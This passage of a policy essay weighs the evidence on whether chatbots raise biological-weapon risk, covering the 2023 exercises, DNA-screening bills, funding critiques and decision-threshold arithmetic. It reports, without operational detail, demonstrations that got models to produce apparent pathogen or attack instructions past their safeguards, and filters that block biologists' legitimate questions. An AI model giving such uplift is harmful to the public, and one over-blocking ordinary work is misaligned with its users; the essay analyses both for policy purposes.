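Congress could have given screening a firmer basis. Two bills were before it when Biden signed the order, and neither became law. Thin evidence was probably not the reason, because by 2026 the evidence and the support were both much stronger and Congress still had not passed a binding law.

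In January 2026 U.S. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*. It would give the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules for everyone who sells synthetic DNA or RNA, or the machines that make them, to customers in the United States, whoever pays for the research. Suppliers would face audits and unannounced tests. The Attorney General could sue individuals who broke the rules for up to $500,000 and companies for up to $750,000. Commerce would have to review the rules at least every two years and report to Congress annually.

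The bill does not mention artificial intelligence. Its sponsors argue that gene synthesis has become cheaper and more sophisticated, that new sequences are getting easier to design, and that the present system, in which several agencies share responsibility, is slow. They describe screening as a "stopgap" until the government has a broader biosecurity strategy.

Evans, Lim and Jeffery (2026), in *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step*, trace part of the bill's inspiration to the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, and no one has said that the bill came out of the chatbot exercises. The commission and several DNA companies endorsed it.

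AI came back into the campaign in June 2026, in an open letter calling for mandatory screening and record-keeping. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI among the signatories, alongside Nobel laureates and the leaders of companies that make synthetic DNA. Senator Ossoff's office quoted the letter when pressing the White House three weeks later. The signatories saw "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers that had kept bad actors from biological weapons would "meaningfully erode". Their claim was more careful than some that officials heard in 2023, when witnesses spoke of what existing models could already do.

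The AI executives who signed the letter were asking Congress to regulate another industry, DNA synthesis. Screening costs AI companies nothing and would reduce the harm their products might do. But DNA makers also signed, and they would pay for the screening, so it is hard to dismiss the letter as self-interest.

Congress has found it easier to agree on something weaker. In July 2026 the House passed the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, which supports voluntary standards. The House Science Committee's page *The Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* promotes the bill as strengthening biosecurity "without regulation". The bill would authorise $5 million a year for NIST from 2027 to 2031, according to the bill-tracking site BillTrack50, and went to a Senate committee the day after the House debated it. The Cotton and Klobuchar bill, as introduced, would give NIST and Commerce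 a great deal to do but would not authorise any money. A good law would have to combine those duties with funding.

Legislation would also have to get through several committees. The Cotton and Klobuchar bill went to Senate Commerce. A separate bipartisan bill on the security of DNA synthesis, introduced on 31 August 2026, went to House Energy and Commerce, as PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* records. NTI wants the sponsors to reconcile the two bills, which were both still pending in mid-November. Mehta and Hopkins blame congressional gridlock and disputes over jurisdiction, which can stop bills that hardly anyone opposes. They also warn that a badly written law could entrench large suppliers, which can afford to comply more easily than small ones.

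In August 2022, before ChatGPT was released or any of the exercises took place, California passed a law requiring one of its state university systems to write guidance on buying from suppliers with safeguards. The law covers far less than Biden's framework did, but it is still in effect.

### Do windows come back?

Screening has come up repeatedly since 2006, under presidents of both parties. Mehta and Hopkins call the present window "narrow", but by their own list it has been open since 2022. It was therefore inaccurate to describe October 2023 as the last chance to act, though fair to call it the last chance under the sitting president. The two may have felt the same to officials whose jobs would end with his presidency.

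Waiting for evidence does less harm when political opportunities recur, but it still delays action. Each time attention faded, screening stayed voluntary for several more years. Advocates could have reduced the delay by commissioning the missing studies during those years, so that the evidence was ready when politicians next took an interest. In biosecurity, they had mostly prepared the proposal instead.

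Bills that have not passed when a new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse. Their sponsors will have to reintroduce them, and NTI is urging them to aim for a law early in the session. They have a practical reason to hurry this time because the November policy is still executive policy, which a later administration can revise. It takes full effect in October 2027, and the next president takes office about fifteen months later, roughly as long as Biden's order lasted.

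## The cost to scientific credibility

Biosecurity advocates will ask the Congress that meets in January 2027 to trust them on many points, and some critics think the 2023 exercises damaged the advocates' credibility. The fear is that scientists make a strong claim on weak evidence, a well-publicised study then finds no effect, and officials stop listening before better evidence arrives. Anyone weighing the benefits of acting early would have to subtract this loss of credibility.

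An invented example shows how large it could be. Suppose that officials hear a warning from someone who may be careful or may be an alarmist, and think each equally likely. Both types raise the alarm 90% of the time when a danger is real. When there is no danger, the careful type raises it 10% of the time and the alarmist 90%, so the average chance of a false alarm is 50%. If officials thought a danger 20% likely beforehand, the warning raises that to

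(0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.50) = 0.18 / 0.58 ≈ 31%

Now suppose that the danger turns out not to exist. The chance that the source is careful falls from 50% to 10%, and the chance that its next warning would be false, if there were no danger, rises to 82%. When it warns of some other danger that officials think 20% likely, they get

0.18 / (0.18 + 0.80 × 0.82) ≈ 22%

The second warning hardly moves them, even if it is right.

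The example assumes that everyone could see the first warning was false. The null results of January 2024 were far less clear, because the studies were small and used 2023 models, while many of the warnings were about later ones. The example also assumes that officials have only the source's word to go on, but someone who can read the scores of both groups in a controlled trial needs to trust the researchers much less. Lost credibility should therefore do the most damage where the evidence is confidential, as much of the evidence about biological weapons is.

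### Tornadoes and swine flu

Weather forecasters have some of the best data on false alarms, because they issue many warnings and soon find out which were right. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people than otherwise expected and injured 14% to 32% more. They also concluded that the weather service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes.

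False alarms don't always make people ignore later warnings. *Crying Wolf* (1998), Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter's study of two 1996 hurricanes, found that an earlier false alarm was not an important factor in whether coastal residents evacuated. Around three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, yet many people still take shelter.

The comparison with 2023 is loose. Residents of a tornado-prone county get repeated warnings from the same office and can see afterwards whether a tornado came. Officials in Washington heard a handful of warnings, from overlapping groups, about something that might be years away. They could not conclude from a year without an attack, or from a null result, that the warning had been false.

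The swine flu campaign of 1976 is a closer comparison, because it was a national policy based on early evidence about a pathogen. A new strain had killed a soldier at an army base in New Jersey and infected other recruits. President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country, and more than 40 million people got the vaccine in about eleven weeks. The expected pandemic never came, and officials stopped the campaign in December. Researchers later estimated that the vaccine had caused roughly one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 400 cases.

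Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg reviewed the decision for the next administration in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978). They criticised specialists for overconfidence in theories based on meagre evidence. They also criticised officials for deciding more than they had to and paying too little attention to their institutions' long-term credibility. The government could have ordered the vaccine and decided later whether to use it. Biden's order mostly avoided this mistake, because it commissioned studies and a consultation on open-weight models without committing anyone to restrict them.

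The damage that the 1976 swine flu campaign did to public trust is harder to establish than its reputation suggests. During the swine flu pandemic of 2009–10, about a quarter of Americans were willing to have the new vaccine, a slightly larger share than in 1976. These figures don't show that the 1976 campaign did no harm, because the later pandemic was real and its vaccination campaign ran for longer. The 1976 campaign also had identifiable victims, whereas the 2023 AI order did not. If a false alarm damages trust mainly when the precaution hurts people, the 2023 measures carried much less risk than a mass vaccination.

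### A complaint from Congress

The clearest sign that officials had noticed the quality of the evidence is a letter dated 14 December 2023, six weeks after Biden signed the order. Three Democrats and three Republicans on the House Science Committee wrote to NIST, the standards agency, about its new AI Safety Institute, which was going to fund outside research. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence* (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2023) quotes their complaint that findings in AI safety were "often self-referential" and lacked the quality that comes from revising work after expert criticism. They cited RAND's preliminary report as an example of work that had not been through robust review.

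"Self-referential" fairly describes the citations that 1a3orn had traced a month earlier, several of which led back to one class exercise. RAND's study was a slightly unlucky example, since it had a control group. But the preliminary report had printed alarming extracts without any scores, and the members were entitled to object to that.

According to Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding*, the members wanted a briefing on how NIST would award grants, and they were worried about evaluation methods that lacked validity and research hidden behind corporate secrecy. They also warned that developing good tests could take years and should not be rushed. Their response was a loss of credibility in one sense, but they did not ask NIST to drop the subject. They asked for better studies, which is what one would hope for from politicians who had read a weak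 one.

The letter had a wider effect because its criticism covered AI safety research in general. *Response to RFI Related to NIST’s Assignments Under the AI Executive Order*, which the research institute Data & Society sent to NIST in February 2024, credits the letter with noting that AI safety methods, and claims about AI itself, "are contested and lack scientific validity". The members' published criticisms were milder. They had complained of disagreement and poor review but had not called the whole field invalid. Their criticism had been exaggerated when it was repeated, much as the claims about the MIT class had been. Researchers with no connection to biology could now have their work treated with suspicion.

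### One funder behind most of the papers

1a3orn made a more personal charge, which was that most of the weak papers had the same source of money. *Propaganda or Science* lists grants from Open Philanthropy to the people and organisations in the chain of citations:

| Recipient | Connection with the evidence | Grants, according to 1a3orn |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Employed two authors of the MIT paper | About $1.4 million |
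| Helena | Think tank linked to the meeting statement on AI and biosecurity | $500,000 |
| Sandbrink | Wrote the overview of language models and design tools | $77,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | Cited the MIT exercise in a paper on catastrophic risks | At least $4 million |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | Published the policy paper on open models | At least $5 million |

These come to about $11 million, although 1a3orn puts the total at "at least tens of millions". Most of the money went to organisations that work on many subjects, so the total is a poor guide to what anyone spent on the biological claims. The Center for AI Safety, however, went further than its source when it cited the class exercise to support the statement that chatbots could give step-by-step instructions for making the deadliest known pathogens while evading safety protocols. Soice and colleagues had said that chatbots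 could not yet take a non-expert through the whole process.

1a3orn offered two explanations for why Open Philanthropy funded the experiments. It might have wanted to know the truth and, through an oversight, paid for experiments that could not establish it. Or it might have wanted something that looked enough like science to cite in a footnote. 1a3orn allowed that the real explanation could lie between the two.

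Later events count against the harsher explanation, that Open Philanthropy was buying conclusions. RAND, which had received far more from Open Philanthropy than SecureBio had, published a null result. Esvelt and two SecureBio colleagues then told NIST that current models did not seem to raise biological risk significantly. The papers could also lean in one direction even if everyone involved was honest. A funder that worries about catastrophe will tend to support researchers who share the worry, and people who already believe that chatbots are dangerous may feel less need for a control group.

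The charge reached a much larger audience through Politico, which reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of AI fellows across Washington. According to the summary in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), more than a dozen fellows worked in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators leading on AI legislation each had one, as did Blumenthal, who had chaired the hearing at which Amodei testified. Blumenthal's fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Critics feared that the fellows would draw attention to distant dangers and away from rules that would constrain technology companies sooner.

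None of this shows that a fellow changed a provision. The arrangement was legal under a 1970 law that allows non-profits to pay for government staff. Buchanan, the former White House adviser, told the Washington Examiner that Biden and Trump had both used that law to hire AI experts, and that he himself had followed the ethics rules. The funding was also small compared with ordinary lobbying. Lazzaro notes that five of the biggest technology companies together spent almost $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022.

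In a brief account of its support for RAND, Open Philanthropy said that Matheny could spend a $2.5 million gift at his discretion, and that he had chosen to spend it on a training programme in technology policy and a fund for research that policymakers need. It said his earlier work had impressed it. That freedom partly answers the charge that the funder was buying results, but an outsider could still suspect that the two sides agreed from the start. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune supports Open Philanthropy, seems to have recognised the problem. In 2025 he transferred a stake in Anthropic, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. That was two years after the order, too late to change how the 2023 papers looked.

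### Who profits from alarm?

Senator Cruz took the accusation further in a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee. He argued that Biden's order would "protect powerful and established AI companies", and described Open Philanthropy as their charitable arm. That description is inaccurate, because the money came from Moskovitz, not the companies. His argument about competition is stronger, because a company that keeps its weights private would gain from a rule against publishing them. But the order contained no such rule, and its reporting requirements applied to developers of the largest models, which were mostly the established companies.

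By 2026 the same companies were often playing down the danger. The New York Times obtained more than a dozen conversations in which scientists and chatbots had discussed biological attacks. Several were with Esvelt. According to The Star, which carried the article, Google said its biologists had judged his chats with Gemini harmless and based on public information. OpenAI denied that an exchange with ChatGPT would "meaningfully increase someone's ability to cause real-world harm". Alexandra Sanderford of Anthropic said there was an enormous difference between plausible-sounding text and what a person would need to act.

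Sceptics had used these arguments, including the principle of substitution, against the MIT exercise. The arguments may well be correct, but they are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's post of July 2023, which relied on the company's own unpublished tests. OpenAI gave a similar reply about a doctor who had consulted ChatGPT and whom Indian police had arrested on suspicion of trying to extract a toxin for an attack. The company said he had sought information that was already accessible online.

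A company benefits most when officials think the technology is dangerous but the company's own product is safe. That incentive would explain both the warnings and the reassurances, even if nobody lied. It is also a reason to prefer tests that companies neither design nor interpret.

Alarm also hurts AI companies. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026) reports that researchers complained about the biological restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful model, and that the company loosened them that August. According to The Star, AI companies have also backed a study that found chatbots weren't particularly helpful for the range of tasks needed to make a virus. They would not have backed it if they simply wanted to frighten people.

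### Sceptics overreached as well

*Apathy and hyperbole cloud the real risks of AI bioweapons*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2024, describes how the MIT exercise became famous. *Science* ran a news story about it, many other reports followed, and this coverage helped bring the subject to policymakers "at the highest levels". The article gives no example of an official who changed a decision as a result, so it is better evidence that the exercise drew attention than that it affected policy.

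The Bulletin article objected to hype partly because officials who concentrate on chatbots may neglect other threats. It also agreed with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that laboratory skill is a major barrier. It was equally critical of apathy, and called for structured assessments by states, outside experts or a scientific body under the Biological Weapons Convention. The US State Department sponsored the article, and the US government had earlier acted on the warnings it criticized.

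*The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, which Aidan Peppin and colleagues presented at a conference in 2025, reviewed the published studies and found them to be at an early stage and often speculative or limited in their methods. It concluded that scientific evidence did not support popular concerns about AI and biological risk, and that the models of the time posed no immediate danger. The review also found that Gryphon had been involved in three of the four chatbot studies in its table. This weakens the null results a little as well as the warnings, because the RAND and OpenAI studies involved some of the same people and so are not two separate refutations.

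Peppin and colleagues made a mistake of their own. The heading of their table states that every study with an internet comparison found a non-significant increase in risk. One of those studies was Anthropic's test of Claude 3, for which the table itself gives "minor uplift" and calls the statistical significance unclear. More importantly, they moved from small studies that found no significant effect to the conclusion that chatbots do not meaningfully increase the risk, which the studies had too little power to show. Four of the thirteen authors worked for the AI companies Cohere and Mistral, and Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models. If shared funding is a reason to read the MIT paper with care, that is a reason to read this one with care. (Other authors had no such tie. They included Kapoor, and also Casper, who has argued for more regulation of AI companies.)

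The review quotes a firmer verdict from January 2024. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises Congress, wrote that language models did "not significantly increase the risk" of a biological weapon, because they provided nothing new beyond the internet. Yet after hearing and rejecting the warnings about chatbots, the commission helped inspire the Cotton and Klobuchar bill on DNA screening, and endorsed it. Its disbelief did not spread to biosecurity in general, as the theory of lost credibility would lead us to fear it might.

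### Did officials stop listening?

No published survey appears to have measured whether the events of 2023 changed how much officials or scientists trust later warnings. The available evidence is indirect and comes from their actions, and most of it suggests that warnings still work.

Some of the methods have barely changed. CivAI, a non-profit that shows people what AI can do, built an app that gets popular models to produce what look like detailed instructions for making dangerous pathogens. CivAI gave about two dozen private demonstrations to lawmakers' offices, congressional committees and national security officials, according to TIME's *The AI Safety Demo That Caused Alarm in Washington* (January 2026). TIME's reporter could not tell whether the instructions would work, though CivAI said independent biologists had found them largely correct. Anthropic's own trials had put one of the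 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, below the company's threshold for danger.

Like the box of test tubes, CivAI's demonstration had no comparison group, but it was enough to refute the claim that safeguards prevented such answers. One of CivAI's founders recalled showing the app to senior congressional staff, who were shocked because an AI company's lobbyists had recently assured them that the claim was true.

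CivAI has also made claims that need much stronger evidence. In August 2025 it estimated that AI had raised the number of people able to recreate a certain kind of virus from 30,000 in 2022 to 200,000, and would raise it to 1.5 million in 2028. *AI is making it easier for bad actors to create biosecurity threats* (Gross, 2025) reports these numbers without explaining how CivAI reached them. The same article quotes an AI adviser to the United Nations as saying that AI had brought bioengineering within reach of an ambitious high school student with some of the right tools. At about that time, novices were finishing a trial in Active Site's laboratory, and only one in twenty of those with AI completed the core tasks. The trial doesn't refute CivAI's estimate, which concerns a different population. But these claims suggest that the field did not learn from 2023 to wait for measurements.

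Other officials have put on demonstrations themselves. According to OECD's *US Lawmakers Alarmed by AI Models Generating Terrorist Instructions* (2026), researchers from the Department of Homeland Security showed Congress in April 2026 that models without their safeguards would give instructions for terrorist attacks. Two months earlier, Hersman and Nelson (2026) opened an article in TIME with Casagrande carrying his test tubes into the White House complex. They were still using the story two years after the null results, so those results had evidently not made it embarrassing to tell.

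The Trump administration is the best place to look for signs that officials disbelieved the warnings, because at first it did less about biological security than the Biden administration. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that as many as 30 people in the White House worked on the issue at the end of Biden's term, and that at times under Trump nobody there worked on it full time. No official has given the quality of the 2023 evidence as a reason for the cuts, which came amid wider reorganisations, though such cuts are what one would expect if officials had decided that the warnings were exaggerated. A White House official told the newspaper that the administration's commitment to the issue was "clear and ongoing".

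The administration then changed course in the spring of 2026, after new models proved able to break into computer networks. Fortune's *Trump’s AI policy team is on the cusp of implementing many Biden-era* (2026) reported that by May the administration was close to adopting many of the policies it had criticised. OpenAI then briefed the White House and half a dozen agencies on biological risks. Hacking seems to have persuaded officials because they could see it happen. This partly supports the critics' view that demonstrated effects are more convincing than forecasts, but it also means that a disappointing forecast in one field didn't stop officials from believing evidence in another.

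Congress has been even easier to alarm. The AI executives' letter on screening in June got attention well beyond biosecurity circles, including in *Tech Leaders Say AI-Created Bioweapons Are Getting Too Easy To Make* (Williams, 2026). *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that one House Democrat called for acting "with urgency" in September, after Anthropic insiders warned that AI could end humanity. But WPLG's *Lawmakers pay growing attention to AI risks* (2026) describes Trump as largely brushing the concerns off. In a December letter, Bill Gates warned the incoming Congress of a "large-scale bioterrorism attack" and urged it to adopt a seven-step agenda in its first 100 days (Faisal, 2026, *Bill Gates Warns Congress AI Could Enable a 'Large-Scale Bioterrorism Attack'*).

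Politicians may pay attention to a frightening warning without trusting the person giving it, though, because ignoring it looks risky. Many of those now listening were not involved in 2023 and may never have heard of the MIT class. The safety institute that worried the House Science Committee did keep supporters in both parties. In May 2025 the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House China Committee (2025) asked for it to have a larger role, though their concern was Chinese AI, not biology.

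Scientists' views are harder to determine. The New York Times showed its transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. Some found the chatbots' suggestions realistic or useful to skilled biologists. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist, doubted that an amateur could follow instructions for anything as complex as a virus, but he was still concerned about experienced users. The experts seem to have judged the answers on their content, and their disagreement was about laboratory skill. None of them cited the failings of the 2023 tests as a reason to dismiss the new transcripts.

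Supporters of open-weight models most clearly lost trust. After critics objected that the hackathon team had trained its model on published virology papers, the team revised its preprint to say that this training had made no real difference. 1a3orn could find no experiment in the paper supporting this, and so trusted its conclusions less. A commenter who otherwise defended the concern about biology agreed that the research so far seemed "unfortunately biased". Another recalled one of the paper's authors saying that the release of Llama 2 had harmed everyone on Earth.

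Their mistrust was only partial. One supporter of open models conceded that "AI isn't useful for making bioweapons" would eventually be a losing argument, and asked instead for evidence that AI helps with weapons more than with other work. A good study could provide that evidence. It matters whether developers of open models find such a study believable, because they decide whether to publish a model's weights, and in most cases publication would be legal.

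## How much evidence advocates and officials should require

Officials can work out how likely a danger has to be to justify each measure. They should count the damage that a false alarm would do to trust, along with the measure's more obvious drawbacks.

### A rule for when to act

Let *p* be the probability that the risk is real, and *H* the harm that the measure would then avert. *C* is the measure's cost, and *K* is the loss of trust if the alarm proves false. *H*, *C* and *K* have to be in the same units, such as dollars. If the risk is real, acting brings a gain of *H* − *C*. If it isn't, acting brings a loss of *C* + *K*. The average gain from acting is therefore

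p(H − C) − (1 − p)(C + K)

which is greater than zero when

p > (C + K) / (H + K)

The following numbers are illustrative. A cheap precaution might avert a harm of 100, cost 1 and put 1 unit of trust at risk:

(1 + 1) / (100 + 1) ≈ 2%

A burdensome restriction might avert the same harm, but cost 40 and put 10 units of trust at risk:

(40 + 10) / (100 + 10) ≈ 45%

Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that chatbots help novices a lot should support the precaution and oppose the restriction. The same is true at 10% or 40%, so they don't need a precise estimate.

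Trust affects the required probability more for the cheap precaution than for the restriction. If the precaution put 10 units of trust at risk instead of 1, the required probability would rise from 2% to 10%. Leaving trust out of the calculation for the restriction would lower the required probability only from 45% to 40%. The size of *K* also depends on what people say when they act. A government that commissions a study and learns there is no danger loses very little trust, because the purpose was to find out. If it announces an imminent danger to get the study approved, it risks its reputation on a claim it can't yet support.

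Some measures do good even if the risk is not real. If *B* is that benefit, and *H* counts only the extra harm that chatbots would cause, the rule becomes

p > (C + K − B) / (H + K)

If *B* is at least *C* + *K*, the measure is worth taking even if chatbots add nothing. This may well be true of synthesis screening, although nobody has a good estimate of *B*.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule needs a probability, and in 2023 people disagreed widely about what it was. One adviser might say 60% and another 5%. An official can't use the rule to decide which of them is right, but can use it to see where the disagreement matters. Both advisers should accept the precaution that requires a probability of 2%, but they will disagree about the restriction that requires 45%. It is therefore practical to start with measures that impose little burden, since people can agree on them before settling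 the argument about chatbots.

Adding everyone's losses together hides who bears them. Limits on open-weight models would mainly burden the people who build and use them, while any protection would be spread across the whole population. When an advocate raises a false alarm, colleagues who never said anything alarming also lose trust. Because the advocate bears only part of that loss, advocates have a reason to warn too readily.

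Staying silent can damage trust as well. If officials dismissed a warning and an attack followed, the public would have good reason to doubt their next reassurance. Adding this loss of trust to *H* lowers the probability needed to justify acting.

The rule compares acting only with never acting. Its most serious omission is that officials in October 2023 could also have waited.

### The value of waiting

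RAND published its controlled results 87 days after Biden signed the order. With only twelve teams in the main comparison, could the study have changed anyone's decision? Assume again a starting probability of 20%, and that the study had a 30% chance of detecting a real effect. (That corresponds to an effect about half as large as the one it could detect reliably.) A null result lowers the 20% to 16%. A significant result would have raised it to

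(0.20 × 0.30) / (0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.05) = 0.06 / 0.10 = 60%

For the cheap precaution, 16% and 60% are both far above the required 2%, so the official should act whatever RAND finds. Waiting brings no benefit and gives up 87 days of protection. At a probability of 20%, the precaution is worth 0.20 × 100 − 1 − 0.80 × 1 = 18.2. If that value is spread evenly over ten years, the delay causes a small loss, about 0.4 out of 18.2.

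The burdensome restriction is different, because 60% is above the required 45%. A significant result would have turned a no into a yes. There was only a 10% chance of one, so the information was worth

0.10 × (0.60 × 100 − 40 − 0.40 × 10) = 0.10 × 16 = 1.6

A trial with 80% power would have been worth 7.6, nearly five times as much. Anyone seriously considering a burdensome restriction should therefore have funded a larger trial instead of waiting for RAND's.

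RAND's null result does not change either decision. The order did not limit the release of models, so it is hard to find a provision that officials should have dropped because of the study. Waiting would have improved officials' defence of the order much more than the order itself.

The calculation changes when a developer is about to publish a model's weights. If a trial finds a large effect a month after the release, it is too late to limit that model, and the 7.6 is lost. Suppose that delaying the release until the trial ends has a downside of 2. The net benefit of delaying is then 7.6 − 2 = 5.6, even though a 20% probability is far too low to justify a lasting limit. This assumes that nobody else publishes a comparable model in the meantime and that the trial ends on time.

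The second assumption is a problem for laboratory trials. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that its evidence on biological risk remained ambiguous despite an extensive laboratory trial it had supported, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Biden's order had required a report from the Commerce Department, whose telecommunications agency, NTIA, produced *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). The report suggests judging how much time there is by the "policymaking runway", the time between the best closed models gaining an ability and open-weight models gaining it. Researchers can test the closed models during that time and treat the results as an early warning.

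By late 2025 open models trailed closed ones by less than a year, while the Active Site trial took more than a year. A laboratory trial that started when a closed model came out would probably end after open models had caught up. A trial of written tasks can be finished in a few months, so it may be the best evidence anyone can get before a release.

### Matching measures to evidence

A demonstration can show that a model will give a worrying answer. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions, can show that newer models answer better than older ones. A controlled trial on paper measures how much a model improves people's written work, but only a laboratory trial measures what people can make with its help. Romero-Severson and colleagues call the danger from this practical help "real uplift risk", to distinguish it from gains in knowledge.

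A sensible ladder asks for more of this evidence as the burden of a measure rises:

| Measure | Evidence to require | Provisions of 2023 | Did officials have the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Research and consultation** | A demonstration | National Academies study, Homeland Security's risk evaluation, testing tools, consultation on open-weight models | Yes |
| **Reporting by developers** | A benchmark or repeated tests that show improvement | Reports on powerful models | Probably, if they had seen Gryphon's unpublished comparison of model versions |
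| **Screening of DNA orders** | A controlled trial, unless there is a good case without AI | Condition on federal research funding | No trial, but a good older case |
| **Temporary hold on a release** | A controlled trial of an earlier or similar model, or strong enough grounds to run one before release | None | Not needed |
| **Lasting limit on releases** | A controlled trial and a laboratory trial, compared with models already available | None | No |

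On this ladder, the evidence could support most of the measures in the order. The lower reporting threshold for models trained on biological sequences and the guidelines for government data don't fit on it. The exercises tested chatbots, so officials needed separate evidence about biological design tools, such as a benchmark.

The hackathon paper recommended measures that were much too restrictive for the evidence it presented. Liability and compulsory insurance for developers who release model weights could limit releases, and the paper supported them with only a demonstration. The MIT paper's recommendations were closer to what the evidence justified, since they included outside testing and screening.

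Benchmarks are most useful while models are failing them. Anthropic reports that its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer use those tests to argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing them isn't a strong argument that the risk is high either. Benchmarks may also underestimate a model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points out that a model can be more capable with software that lets it plan and use other tools than it is alone.

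Laboratory trials can fail because the tasks are too easy or too hard. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes an eight-person pilot the company ran in 2024. The people with only the internet did surprisingly well at the basic laboratory tasks, which left little room for a model to help, and the company found no evidence of uplift. In Active Site's much larger trial, hardly anyone finished the core tasks with or without a model. Researchers learn most when perhaps a third or a half of the control group succeeds, and they can check this with a pilot before spending a million dollars.

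Advocates and officials should also consider evidence that is not on the ladder. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that policymakers should use modelling, simulations, adversarial testing and historical experience as well as observed harms. That is reasonable, since the purpose is to prevent a pandemic, not to wait for one. CBS News also reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists over suspected misuse. That case is a reason to look harder at who might be trying to misuse AI, which trials of novices cannot show.

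### Thresholds that people have used

The American government made its main decision about open-weight models in July 2024. After reading 332 public comments, NTIA recommended that the government monitor the models but not restrict them for now. It found too little evidence to establish either that restrictions were warranted or that they would never be appropriate. It wrote that restrictions on releasing weights would impose substantial burdens and "should require significant evidence of risk".

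NTIA's test for marginal risk was stricter than a comparison with a search engine. The risk had to be greater than each of the risks from closed models, other technologies, and open-weight models already in circulation. The last condition makes sense because a restriction can't remove models that people have already downloaded. But it also lets small increases in danger add up, since every release raises the baseline officials use to judge the next one.

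NTIA wanted officials to decide in advance what they would do if the evidence changed. In an example at the end of its report, the decision depends on how much training a person would still need to make a weapon with AI and how easily that person could get the materials. If someone with a master's degree could do it with materials sold without legal restrictions, officials would consider limiting certain models or the materials. If the law already controlled those materials tightly, they would do nothing. NTIA offered this only to illustrate the process, but it improves on most of the debate about uplift by making officials consider whether controlling something other than the model would work better.

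NTIA's reasoning had two weaknesses. First, it stated in one passage that no current model offered uplift over information on the internet, which small studies that found no uplift could not establish. On the same page it called the comparison with search engines and closed models unclear, which was a fairer summary. Second, its recommendation depended on monitoring, and it admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks. When Trump revoked Biden's order six months later, the decision not to restrict the models remained in place, but officials lost the mandatory reports from developers, which would have been one of their best sources.

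AI companies have set a much lower threshold for their own products. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards before it had determined that the model needed them, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education develop weapons. The safeguards included automatic filters that block a narrow class of information about weapons, and more than a hundred security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights. Anthropic accepted that the filters might sometimes block legitimate questions, and said it might remove or adjust the protections if it later found them unnecessary.

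OpenAI did something similar two months later with ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and carry out tasks. The company had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it reasoned that several improvements that each looked minor could together push its models past the threshold. Boaz Barak of OpenAI said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without such safeguards, according to Fortune (2025).

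Part of OpenAI's evidence resembled Gryphon's work in 2023. Seven experts each spent three to five hours with a version of the model that did not refuse requests, and judged how much it would help different kinds of people. They expected the largest benefit for graduate students and researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience. They also found errors that could delay a partly trained person by months. These judgements about uplift had no control group, but they were good enough for OpenAI to decide on safeguards. The safeguards applied to its own product and the company could change them, whereas waiting for a trial to finish before applying them would have exposed the public to the full risk.

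"We can't rule it out" would be a terrible reason to ban the release of open-weight models, because developers could hardly ever rule out the risk. It is a good reason for a company to add filters that it can remove the following month. But filters have drawbacks, including leaving some biologists' ordinary questions unanswered. Companies should publish how often this happens so that outsiders can judge whether the filters are still worth having.

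### Agreeing on the response in advance

Anthropic's safeguards came from a policy of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of ability, the company would introduce stricter protections. In the first version of the policy, from 2023, Anthropic also committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

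Several of the academics whom Casper and colleagues criticised for demanding too much evidence have proposed that governments make commitments of this kind. Some fiscal and disaster policies already work this way. People who disagree about when dangerous models will arrive can still agree on what to do if they arrive. In 2023, people like Amodei and 1a3orn could have agreed that a specified result in a specified trial would justify a temporary hold on releases, and each would have expected the trial to prove them right.

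The academics also want policy to produce the evidence that later policy will depend on. They want governments to encourage testing before release, and testers to publish the conditions of their tests, including whether the developer paid them and whether they were free to report bad results. They would give independent researchers legal protection for good-faith testing, since companies' terms of service often forbid the necessary methods. Companies would disclose more about their safety tests and about what happens once people are using a model. Governments would also strengthen defences that work whether or not AI is involved, such as checks by vendors of biological materials.

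These proposals would supply much of what was missing in 2023. Protection for independent researchers might matter most, because it would allow people who neither sell models nor campaign against them to run the comparison. The if-then commitments are more difficult, because they work only if the test gives a clear result. Anthropic found its own thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected, citing biology as an example. It applied the safeguards anyway, but wrote that its internal doubts made "a weak external case" for asking the rest of the industry to act.

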